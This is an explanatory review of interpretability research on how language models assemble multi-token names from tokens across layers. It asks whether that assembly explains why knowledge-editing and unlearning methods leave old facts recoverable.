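# How language models assemble multi-token names, and whether this explains the limits of knowledge editing and unlearning

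## Names, tokens, and what editing and unlearning try to change

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, and the trained weights store many facts. For example, a model will usually continue "The Space Needle is in" with "Seattle". Developers sometimes want to change a stored fact because it is wrong or out of date, or because it concerns a private person or a dangerous technique, but training a new model for every correction is far too expensive. Knowledge editing replaces a chosen fact by altering a small part of the weights. Machine unlearning tries to remove a chosen body of knowledge from the model completely. Both can look successful on the first few questions, but the old knowledge often returns when someone rephrases the question or trains the model a little further.

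A model usually receives a name in pieces, combines the pieces over several steps of computation, and recalls facts about the named thing as it does so. An editing or unlearning method that changes one of these steps may leave the others unchanged. This is one proposed explanation for the failures of these methods, but whether it accounts for them is an open question.

### One prompt through a model

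The Space Needle prompt comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as still common in interpretability research, the study of how such networks work internally.

Before the network processes a prompt, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, each a common word or a fragment of one. "The Space Needle is in" becomes six tokens: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in". The cuts are based on statistics of the training text rather than on meaning, so they often look odd. GPT-2 receives the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea as "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". Each model family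 cuts text in its own way; *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that one version of Meta's Llama needs four tokens for "Colosseum".

By default, a tokenizer splits a given text in one way, called the canonical tokenization. Researchers can also feed the network other splits of the same text. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, give the example of "table", which can enter a model as a single token or as "ta" followed by "ble". In the second case, the network has to identify the word from its two fragments.

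The network first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This is the token's embedding, and at this point it depends only on the token and, in some models, its place in the sequence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2. Each layer contains two components, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each component adds its output to the vector at every position:

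new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The running total at a position is called its residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, compares it to a highway that every component reads from and writes to. Layers only add to the stream, so what an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless a later component cancels it.

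Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. For each token, it scores positions by relevance, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of the information from those positions. In these models, a mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Each token can therefore draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

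The MLP works on each position separately. Leaving out some normalization, it computes MLP(x) = W₂ · σ(W₁ · x), where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Many researchers read this as a kind of lookup. In the reading that matters most for editing, the intermediate vector k = σ(W₁ · x) is the key and the output v = W₂ · k is the value, so that the vector for a subject goes in and facts about the subject come out. (Benz and colleagues point out a second reading, which gives every single neuron its own small key and value.)

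The prompts "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Shuttle is in" open with the same two tokens. The mask prevents any position from drawing on later ones, so the vectors at "The" and "Space" are the same in both prompts at every layer. The vector at "Space" may well contain a guess about what comes next, but the guess is the same in both prompts. At "Need" the name is still incomplete. The last subject token, "le", is the first position that can draw on all four tokens of the name, and the positions after it, "is" and "in", can do so too.

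At the final position, "in", the network converts the top layer's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the network has worked correctly, "Seattle" has the highest probability.

### From pieces to a fact

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). Broadly, a language model recalls such a fact in three stages.

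The network first joins the tokens of a name, a step usually called detokenization. Attention carries information from "The", "Space" and "Need" to "le", where the MLPs combine it into one representation of the name. Joining the tokens doesn't settle who or what the name refers to, because one name can belong to several entities and one entity can have several names, as *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) explains. Entity resolution means forming an internal state that identifies which entity the text refers to.

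Next, the early and middle layers add facts about the entity to the vector at the last subject token, a process called subject enrichment. In this prompt "is in" comes after the name, so the mask prevents it from affecting the vector at "le". The network therefore adds the same information there whether the prompt goes on to ask about the tower's location, height or architect.

The last stage is attribute extraction. By this point the final position has taken in the relation, and attention uses the relation to copy the requested fact, Seattle, from the enriched vector at "le". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the main evidence for the second and third stages, from experiments that block parts of the computation. It divides the process a little differently, starting with enrichment and counting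 the passage of the relation to the final position as a separate step.

Most of the evidence about these stages comes from two tools. One is activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and replaces one internal vector in the second run with the corresponding vector from the first. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that vector was sufficient to carry the difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching from a corrupted prompt into an intact one tests whether a vector was necessary.

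A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on a layer's hidden states to predict some property, such as which entity a name refers to, without altering the model. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information, but not whether the model uses it.

### What an edit should do

An edit replaces the object in a triple, for example to give (Space Needle, located in, Paris). Researchers often choose false targets on purpose. Meng and colleagues built a test set of them, CounterFact, because they reasoned that a model is unlikely to have seen such statements in training, so the new answer must come from the edit.

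The dominant methods follow a plan called locate-then-edit: find the layers that seem to hold the fact, and change only their weights. The best known, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), rewrites one MLP matrix so that the subject's key returns a new value. Three criteria then decide whether an edit has worked, and *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) gives them in roughly this form:

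- Reliability: the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit.
- Generalization: it also gives the new answer to other prompts with the same meaning, such as "You can find the Space Needle in the city of".
- Locality: it gives its old answers to everything unrelated.

The terms vary from paper to paper. Meng and colleagues speak of efficacy, paraphrase and specificity, while Benz and colleagues use "locality" for a different property, the confinement of the change to a small set of weights. The standard for an effective edit also varies. On one of their two benchmarks, Meng and colleagues count an edit as effective only if the new object becomes the model's top answer. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026), which re-examines a later editing method, uses a common but weaker rule, under which the new object need only be more probable than the old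 one. An edit from "Seattle" to "Paris" could meet this rule if "Paris" had a probability of 2 percent and "Seattle" 1 percent.

Locality is hardest to achieve close to the edited fact, so CounterFact checks entities that share the original answer. If an edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. A model should also update other facts that depend on the edited one, but the three criteria do not include this requirement and paraphrase tests do not check it. For example, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *KnowledgeSmith* that a model edited to give Lyon as the capital of France should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the French capital.

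### What unlearning should do

Ideally, an unlearned model would be indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the original data without the part to forget. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) derives two aims from this standard. The model should behave as the retrained model would on the material to forget, and it should perform about as well as before on everything else. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", proposes reserving the term for the retraining standard, applied to a precisely defined set of data, and using other terms for anything looser.

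For a large model, that comparison takes as much compute as the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid, so evaluators mostly use substitutes. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, erase whole concepts, such as Harry Potter, and ask multiple-choice questions about them. Ideally, accuracy drops to 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing among four options, while the model still answers questions about other fantasy novels, keeps its general knowledge and writes coherent text. They also ask the questions in open-ended form, because a model that can no longer produce an answer may still pick it from a list.

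None of this shows that the knowledge is gone, so many researchers add a relearning test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adopts a version from Deeb and Roger, in which the evaluator splits the facts to be forgotten into parts of 80 and 20 percent, chosen so that one part reveals as little as possible about the other. After the model unlearns both parts, the evaluator briefly retrains it on the larger part and tests it on the smaller. A model that had never seen the material would gain little, because the retraining text does not contain the answers. If the answers come back, they were probably in the weights throughout. Unlearning is called shallow when it changes the model's answers but leaves the knowledge in place.

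Luo and colleagues treat editing and unlearning as one optimization problem, in which the goal is to find new weights that keep three penalties small. The first is for missing the target answer on prompts whose answers should change, the second is for any drift on prompts whose answers should stay the same, and the third is for the size of the change to the weights. The target is the new fact in editing and a neutral answer that favors no particular object in unlearning. The general formula has no term for where the network stores the old knowledge or whether any of it remains.

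### The assembly explanation and its rivals

The assembly explanation is the idea that edits and unlearning fail because of the way models put entities together. It consists of four claims:

1. A model builds up its knowledge of an entity over several tokens and several layers.
2. Editing and unlearning methods change only part of this process.
3. Other routes through the model still lead to the old knowledge.
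4. These routes cause the failures that researchers observe.

The first is a claim about ordinary models and could be true even if nobody had ever edited one. Readers can often check the second from a method's description. For example, Suslik and colleagues observe that the prominent methods for erasing concepts work on MLP layers and overlook the token embeddings, which also hold some knowledge.

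The third claim does not follow from the first two, because a process can have many steps and still be easy to interrupt. For example, if all recall about the Space Needle had to pass through a single layer at the token "le", changing that layer would be enough. The third claim requires routes that bypass the changed layer, such as another name for the tower, an unusual token split, facts in the embeddings of the separate pieces, or attention weights that store part of the answer. Even then, the fourth claim could be false, because such a route may carry too little information to matter. The best support for the fourth claim would be an experiment that blocks a particular route and finds that the old answer no longer returns.

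One of several competing explanations is that the training objective is at fault. If a method rewards a model only for changing its outputs, the easiest solution may be to suppress the answer and leave the knowledge behind it alone. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a small case in which a model learns to stop reporting one attribute of its input while still reporting the others. The output for that attribute becomes small, but a slight adjustment might be enough to make the model detect it again. For language models, *Erase or Hide?* (2025) proposes that some neurons learn to suppress the answer during unlearning, while the neurons that carried the knowledge stay intact. The objective-based explanation cannot apply to all methods in the same way, because some don't train on outputs. RMU, for example, scrambles the internal vectors at a chosen layer whenever the forbidden topic comes up.

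Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, suspect that model editing relies on shortcuts. Their example is an edit that changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The objective rewards "English" after her name but doesn't cover cases where "English" would be wrong, so a direct link from the last token of her name to the word "English" satisfies it as well as a new belief about her language would. One way to tell the two apart is to ask the edited model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

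A third rival explanation is entanglement. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) defines it as the degree to which the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep share structure in the network. The paper distinguishes entanglement from localization, which concerns where knowledge is stored, since knowledge could be stored in one small part of the network that also stores much else. Entanglement bears most directly on collateral damage. It explains incomplete removal only indirectly, assuming that developers who want to protect neighboring knowledge settle for a weaker intervention.

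These explanations lead to different expectations. If edits and unlearning fail because of how the model joins the pieces of a name, failures should depend on how many tokens the name has, where it is split, and whether the question uses an alias. If they fail because training only suppresses outputs or creates shortcuts, single-token names should cause trouble just as readily. Comparing single-token and multi-token names therefore tests whether joining tokens matters. It is a weaker test of the role of layers, which still have to add facts to a single-token name. Both explanations can also be true at once. An objective that measures only outputs gives training no reason to remove other routes to a fact if the training prompts never use them, and a resulting failure could count as evidence for either explanation.

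## Reading hidden states and weights for signs of a whole name

The assembly explanation's first claim is that knowledge of an entity builds up over several tokens and layers. Researchers can test much of this claim by observation alone. They run a model on text and inspect its hidden states (the residual-stream vectors at each position and layer), or they examine its weights.

### Neurons that respond to the end of a name

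The idea of detokenization came from work on single neurons, the individual numbers in an MLP's intermediate vector. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained models with a modified nonlinear function in the MLP, which made more of the neurons easy to interpret. They collected the passages on which a neuron responded most strongly. In the early layers, many neurons responded to the last token of a word that the tokenizer had split. One responded to "ing" after "Trend". *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) reports that others responded to "Libertarian", split as "Libert" and "arian".

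Some neurons in the last layers do the opposite and help write a word out in pieces. One responds to "st" and raises the probability of "rag", as in "stragglers". Elhage and colleagues called this exploration informal. In a later note, they warned that a neuron's strongest responses are a poor guide to what it does the rest of the time.

That warning matters for names. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that detect compounds such as "social security". A neuron qualified if it responded to the two words together but not to either word paired with a different one. For each of the 21 compounds, they found many neurons that passed this test almost perfectly. On a wider sample of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. For example,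 one neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

A model can still identify the phrase by combining several such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security", though each also responds to a different set of unrelated phrases. Few other phrases activate all three, so the sum of their responses separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other word pair in the sample. This sharing of neurons, called superposition, lets a layer represent far more items than it has neurons. It suits token sequences particularly well because only one sequence of a given length can end at any position, so two sequences of the same length never need to be active there at once.

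If no neuron responds to only one name, deleting a name by switching off the neurons that respond to it would probably disturb many other phrases. The method probes only a few neurons in one layer, so it cannot detect anything the model builds up over several layers, a limitation that bears directly on the first claim.

### Token erasure

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, looked at whole vectors instead. If the vector at "Wars" represents the film *Star Wars*, it might contain a record of the token "Star". To test this, they trained linear probes on vectors from Meta's Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe takes the vector at one position in one layer and predicts the next token, the current one, or one of the three before it. They trained the probes on general text, then tested them on CounterFact prompts that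 the models answer correctly.

Feucht and colleagues report on their project page that, contrary to what they expected, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens falls steeply at the last subject token over roughly the first ten layers. It does not fall like this at other tokens, including earlier ones in the same name. The same drop occurs at the last tokens of ordinary multi-token words, such as "intermittent".

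Feucht and colleagues turned the drop into a score for any sequence of tokens. Let δ(t, i) be the probability that the probe gives to the correct token at position t + i when it reads the vector at position t in layer 1, minus the same probability in layer 9. For a sequence of n tokens that ends at position q, the score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

For each position t in the sequence, the sum includes a term for each of the two preceding tokens (i = −1 and i = −2). A term is added if the predicted token lies inside the sequence and subtracted if it lies outside. Llama-2 splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". If the probe can no longer read "Cal" from the vector at "g", the score of the full word rises and the score of the fragment "g" + "ary" falls, because "Cal" lies inside the word but outside the fragment. An algorithm then divides a document into non-overlapping pieces,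 taking the highest-scoring sequences first.

In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, "dramatic" scores 0.582, "silences" scores 0.203, and "together" with its comma scores only 0.028. Applied to 500 Wikipedia articles, the method produces about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 45 percent are multi-token words or names. For Llama-3-8b it produces about 900, of which only 5 percent are multi-token words or names. Llama-3's tokenizer has a vocabulary four times as large, and the sequences found for it tend to be longer phrases such as "gold medalists".

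The score detects names poorly. It finds fewer than 2 percent of the multi-token words in the text, and one of its ten highest-scoring items for Llama-2 is a row of 72 equals signs. The results also can't be checked against a true list of a model's internal vocabulary, because nobody has one. The drop in probe accuracy is better evidence than the list of high-scoring items, because it appears consistently in thousands of names and words. But "erasure" is a strong word for this drop, since the probes show only that a linear classifier can no longer recover the separate tokens, and the model may still hold the name in another form.

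### The inner lexicon

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found that it often does. They first tested whether Llama-2-7b distinguishes real words from nonsense. They made nonwords by shuffling the tokens of 10,000 English words, each two to four tokens long, while keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier then labeled each item as a word or nonword based on the four most similar hidden states in its training set.

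The classifier did little better than chance in the first layers. Its accuracy rose between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89 percent in layer 13. It could have been detecting common token combinations rather than complete words, so the researchers repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words. Accuracy reached only 61 percent there, which suggests that the signal depends on the word being complete.

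Next they tried to identify the particular word. They took words that have their own token, such as "cats", and fed them to the model in pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer they compared the vector at the last piece with the input embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary. By layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the original word in more than 80 percent of cases, compared with about 40 percent for misspelled words.

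A word that the tokenizer always splits has no embedding of its own to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues tested these words differently. They took the vector at the word's last token, inserted it into a new prompt in place of a word, and prompted the model to repeat that word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced all the tokens correctly in 64 percent of cases. Feucht and colleagues had found, using probes on the same model, that the separate tokens become increasingly hard to read over the early layers. The two results are compatible if the early layers replace information about the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word, from which later layers can produce the tokens again.

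Kaplan and colleagues call this store of recognizable words an inner lexicon, and propose that attention first gathers the pieces and the MLPs then supply the word. A word's representation may combine several vectors, and the model may retrieve it in more than one layer, so they don't picture the lexicon as a dictionary with one entry per word. The lexicon is also incomplete. For 22.6 percent of the multi-token words, no layer produced a vector from which the model could repeat the word.

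The vectors also work as ordinary input. The researchers converted them into new vocabulary entries, so that each multi-token word became a single token, and briefly trained the new entries without changing the original weights. On Wikipedia text, the model predicted the next token with 51.9 percent accuracy, compared with 52.2 percent before the change. Accuracy fell to 47.3 percent when they instead built the entries by averaging the embeddings of each word's pieces. The vectors therefore contain useful information that the pieces lack before the model processes them.

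### Pairs of tokens in the first attention layer

All of these results depend on the texts that researchers chose to run. Kamoda and colleagues avoided that by working from the weights alone. They studied the smallest GPT-2, whose first layer has 12 attention heads, parallel units that each score positions with their own weights. Written compactly, the score that a head gives to position j when it updates position i is

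score(i, j) = xᵢ W xⱼᵀ + b xⱼᵀ, with x = (e + p) / σ

Here e is the token's embedding, p is a learned vector for its position, σ is a scaling factor from normalization, and W and b come from the head's weights. Multiplying this out gives six terms. One of them, eᵢ W eⱼᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ), compares the two tokens regardless of their positions, so the researchers could calculate it for every pair in the vocabulary without running the model.

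They fixed the current token as "iens" and ranked all 50,257 possible earlier tokens. In head 7, "sap" scored highest, which makes "sapiens", and "Al" came second, which makes "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top tokens in the same head included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Across the vocabulary, head 7 tended to give high scores to pairs that are common in web text, with a ranking score of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. Head 1 scored 0.40, since it mostly links a token to copies of itself. Two other terms depend only on position and favor nearby tokens. Together, the terms direct attention to an earlier token that is both close and a likely partner.

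This shows that some knowledge of which names exist lies in attention weights at the bottom of the network, and editing an MLP in a higher layer doesn't change those weights. The finding covers only the start of the process. The scores determine which tokens a head attends to, but they don't explain how later layers use the information or how the model avoids joining a complete single-token word to its neighbor. The method suits GPT-2 better than newer models, many of which encode position differently and have no bias terms.

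### Mentions of the same entity

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* tests whether hidden states distinguish Georgia the country from Georgia the U.S. state, and whether different names for the same entity have similar hidden states. It uses about 160,000 sentences with labeled mentions and five models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3. Causal attention prevents a mention from drawing on later words, so the researchers give the model each sentence twice and take the vector at the last token of the mention in the second copy.

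They then form a cluster around the average vector of each entity. Purity is the share of the cluster that belongs to the entity, and inverse purity is the share of the entity's mentions that the cluster captures. The researchers combine the two into a single score between 0 and 1. Before measuring, they compress the vectors to 20 dimensions, because even random vectors score well in a high-dimensional space. The compression uses the entity labels to choose dimensions that separate entities well, so the scores show what someone with the labels could extract from the vectors. Static word vectors processed the same way scored much lower.

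For ambiguous names, the overall score in Llama-2-7b rises from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at layer 8. For entities with several names, it rises from 0.30 to 0.81. Across the models, separation peaks about a fifth of the way through the network (layers 6 to 8 in Llama-2-7b) and then declines. Llama-2-7b still scores only 0.5 on entities whose names look very different, such as the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which also appears as "Taugrés".

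The paper connects this separation to the model's answers in a small test, which asked about an organization's founding or headquarters using different names for it. The model gave its most common answer 71 percent of the time for 20 organizations whose names look similar, and 39 percent of the time for 20 whose names look very different. Scattered hidden states may cause the inconsistency, but an organization's less common name may also appear rarely in training text, which could lower both separation and consistency. In a larger test, the model had to say which of two entities an inserted vector represented, and clear separation correlated only weakly with correct answers (0.18).

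### Rebuilding a name from one vector

The word-repetition exercise can be extended to full names. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) took the vector at the last token of a name and trained one additional input vector to prompt the model to write out the name, keeping the model's weights fixed. They used names from a standard dataset, mostly two or three tokens long, and models from the Pythia and Microsoft Phi families.

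The best models reproduced up to 65 percent of the names exactly, and the middle layers worked best. When the researchers replaced the names with random sequences of three tokens, Phi-2 reproduced only 9 percent, so its last-token vectors are not a general record of recent tokens. How often a name occurs in training text mattered more than how many tokens it has, although common names also tend to be shorter.

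Many of the errors were close in meaning. "Rangoon" came out as "Yangon", another name for the same city, and "Roberto Mancini" as "Carlo Mazzone", another figure in Italian football. Exact matching counts both as failures, so 65 percent understates how often the vector identifies the right entity.

Phi-2's accuracy rose to 93 percent when the model could also see the original sentence, because it could copy the name from the earlier positions. Morand and colleagues conclude that models do not generally store a complete name at its last token, which they say challenges the common assumption that the last token carries the entity's full meaning. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that the spelling is spread over the tokens while the facts seem to be more concentrated at the last one. Averaging the vectors over all tokens of a name made it easier to spell the name but harder to predict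 a related entity, such as the country where a landmark stands.

Measurements on Llama-2-7b, which has 32 layers, don't identify a single layer that completes the entity. The model repeats a word best from layers 5 to 7, mentions of the same entity cluster best at layers 6 to 8, words differ most from nonwords at layer 13, and split words best match their own embeddings at layer 15. These results differ partly because the methods measure different things.

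Morand and colleagues tested this by setting the output of one attention or MLP block to zero while the model processed a name, then measuring how similar the resulting vector was to the original. Removing any single block outside the first layer made almost no difference. They also compared the final vector with the output of each block and found that no layer dominated. They conclude that there is "no clear location" where the representation is complete, and describe its construction as smooth, gradual and heavily superposed.

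This is the most direct support in these studies for the idea that assembly is spread over layers. But the check removes only one block at a time, so it cannot distinguish a process in which every layer contributes a little from one in which several layers can each assemble the name on their own. Morand and colleagues suggest that training may encourage such redundant circuits. The check also measures how similar the vectors are, not whether the model's answers change, and a small change to a vector could still remove the part that a particular fact depends on.

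### One person, two scripts

A harder test is whether a model links different spellings of a name to the same entity. For *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) collected 601 pairs of names, each pair belonging to one person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym. Each name has an established form in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, whether the two names referred to the same person.

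With questions in Marathi, the model recognized 35.1 percent of matching pairs when both names were in Latin letters and 8.5 percent when both were in Devanagari. It rejected nearly all pairs of different people in both scripts. The gap also appeared in Malayalam, which uses a different script and belongs to a different language family.

Familiar spelling seems to matter more than the number of tokens, as it did in the reconstruction of names. Qwen needs about three times as many tokens for a name in Devanagari, so Gopal and colleagues tested whether token count explained the lower performance. They automatically converted the names to Latin letters, which cut their average length from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4, but performance did not reliably recover. It recovered only with the established Latin spelling, which the automatic conversion reproduced for fewer than 5 percent of the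 names.

Much of the missing information was nevertheless inside the model. Probes trained only on hidden states from the Latin version could tell matching from non-matching pairs in the Devanagari version with 92.5 percent accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of pair, compared with 52.5 percent for the model's own answers. Some of the probes' success could come from spelling alone, since a classifier that saw only five features of the written names did just as well. When the researchers chose different-person pairs with more similar names, the probes were still 90.8 percent accurate, while the spelling classifier fell to 79.6 percent.

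These probes detect whether two names match. They show that the model represents a match similarly in Latin and Devanagari scripts, but not that the two forms of one name produce the same vector. Most of the failure arose at the very end, where the model's threshold for answering "yes" was too high. Adding a constant to its score for "yes" raised its accuracy from 52.5 to 87.9 percent without changing any hidden state.

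A probe can read information that the model may not use, so Gopal and colleagues also changed the hidden state at the second name. Replacing the Devanagari vector in one layer with its Latin counterpart moved the model's score toward the correct answer by 2.54 points on average. Transferring only the component along one direction, chosen because the score was sensitive to it, moved the score by 1.30 points. Transferring only the component along the probe's direction moved the score by −0.01 points. The test with Marathi questions covered only 12 name pairs, though 24 pairs with English questions gave the same pattern. The researchers caution that the model may still use the probe's direction in a way this replacement does not reveal.

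## Intervening in the steps that join the pieces of a name

Probes can show that a model represents a whole name, but finding which components build that representation requires changing them. Busigin and Pinter did this in detail, mainly on Llama-2-7b. They count its 32 layers from zero, so their layer 1 is the second layer.

They needed words for which they knew what a successful result looks like. They therefore took 8,933 English words that have a token of their own and ran each one through the model twice, once as a single token and once in pieces. Their measure, canonicity, compares the two resulting vectors at layer 30, near the end of the network:

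canonicity = cosine similarity (vector at the last piece, vector at the single token)

A canonicity of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, so the model has recovered the word from its pieces. Canonicity also tracks what the model predicts next. The model's top next-token prediction matches its prediction after the intact word 78 percent of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24 percent of the time in the lowest fifth.

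Where a word is split can change what the model predicts next. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology", as it does after the intact word. After "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that a split word would get a low canonicity score even if the model represented it in a different but equally usable way.

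### Separating attention from the MLP

Attention and the MLP both help join tokens. Busigin and Pinter separated their roles by pairing words that share one token. In each pair, the model recovers one word well and the other badly.

"Poor", split as "po" + "or", has a canonicity of 0.91, while "error", split as "err" + "or", has only 0.48. Both end in the same token, so any difference at "or" must come from the first token, and only attention can carry it there. Other pairs share the first token instead, such as "folder" and "food", which both start with "fo". The model recovers "folder" (0.94) much better than "food" (0.51). Attention has nearly the same information to carry in both cases, so the difference must arise mostly in how the MLPs process the last token. The researchers collected more than 6,000 pairs of each kind.

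They then used activation patching. For example, they took the attention output at "or" while the model processed "po" + "or", inserted it at the same place while the model processed "err" + "or", and let the second run finish. If that output carries what the model needs, the final vector should move from "error" toward "poor". They scored each patch by the share of the distance it covered:

gap closed = (patched − unpatched) / (successful − unpatched)

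Each term measures similarity to the intact word "poor". The average similarity is about 0.43 in the unpatched runs and about 0.95 in the successfully patched ones.

When the first token differed, patching layer 1's attention output closed 53 percent of the gap, more than patching any other single component. When the last token differed, the same patch closed 1 percent, and patching layer 1's MLP output closed 53 percent. The two 53 percent figures come from different sets of pairs, so they are not shares of one total. Patches taken from unrelated words had little effect. Layer 1 attention mattered less in ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the attention patch closed only 6 percent of a comparable gap.

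Most of the attention effect comes from three of the layer's heads, which together close 39 percent of the gap. Their output has a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 with the embedding of the complete word. Attention therefore seems to send a weak signal about the first token, which the MLP combines with the last token to form the word.

Busigin and Pinter also tested whether the MLP retrieves a stored word, as Kaplan and colleagues had proposed, or computes it gradually. They multiplied the output of layer 1's MLP by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at the normal factor of 1, then declined. Because they found no threshold, they concluded that the MLP does not perform a discrete lookup.

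The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the researchers scaled the MLP's output rather than its input. If the MLP did retrieve a complete stored vector, scaling that vector afterward could produce the same smooth curve. Weakening the attention signal before it reaches the MLP would be a more direct test. When the MLP's output is scaled to zero, the value is still 0.78, well above the average of 0.65 for the worst fifth of splits, so other layers can evidently partly compensate.

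### Longer words and other models

In a word with more than two pieces, the middle pieces help pass information from the first piece to the last. Busigin and Pinter tested this with pairs of words that differ only in the first token. They replaced the vectors at the middle pieces of the successful word with those from the failed one. Because the middle tokens are identical, any damage must come from information that these positions had picked up from the first token. Replacing the vectors at all the middle positions at layer 2 lowered canonicity by 9 percent in three-piece words and 21 percent in five-piece words.

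Each middle position acts as a relay for two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the position before it. In five-piece words, corrupting all the relays together did 1.6 times as much damage as the sum of corrupting each one separately. The relays can therefore partly replace one another, a small example of the redundancy that the assembly explanation requires.

Words with more pieces take more layers to assemble, but each extra piece adds fewer layers. For two-piece words in Llama-2-7b, the vector at the last piece carries enough information by layer 2 to close 80 percent of the gap. Three-piece words reach that point by layer 5, and six-piece words by layer 6. When the pairs of three-piece words differ in the middle piece instead of the first, layer 3 is enough, because the information has less distance to cover.

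The division of labor between attention and MLP appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but the depth varied with how a model encodes position. Rotary encoding, common in newer models, makes attention scores depend directly on the distance between tokens. Older models such as GPT-2 use learned position vectors, so an attention head has to compute which token came just before. ALiBi, a third scheme, lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The table gives the layer by which five of the models close 80 percent of the gap.

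| Model | Position encoding | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Rotary | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Size, tokenizer and training data do not separate the fast models from the slow ones. For instance, GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-1.3B share a tokenizer and a training corpus, but GPT-J-6B, which uses rotary position encoding, joins two pieces by layer 1, while GPT-Neo-1.3B, which uses learned positions, joins them by layer 5. Busigin and Pinter suggest that an attention head with access to relative position can find the preceding token in a single step, but they have not tested this.

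### From split words to real names

All of these words have a token of their own, and the researchers split them artificially. Busigin and Pinter call this a limitation because the method needs an intact version for comparison, which a real multi-token name doesn't have. The difference could matter a great deal, because "poor" rarely appears as "po" + "or" in training, while the tokens of "Space Needle" appear together every time the name is written that way. Training could therefore lead a model to assemble familiar names more directly, without relying on the general process that recombines unusual splits.

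Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, confirmed that models depend on joining the pieces of words when they answer questions. They gave three models ordinary exam questions split into single characters. On an easy science test, Gemma-2-9B lost 3.5 points of accuracy, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B lost 35.8. They then removed the component of the hidden states that points toward each original token. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal started in the early layers and hardly changed when it started late. Blocking attention between the characters of a token also did the most damage in early layers.

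In the Llama model, only about a quarter of the tokens were readable in the early layers, but removing those caused a large drop in accuracy. Most of the others became readable later, and removing them then made little difference. The model may therefore have used a word before the layer where a probe reads it best. But these inputs were also artificial splits.

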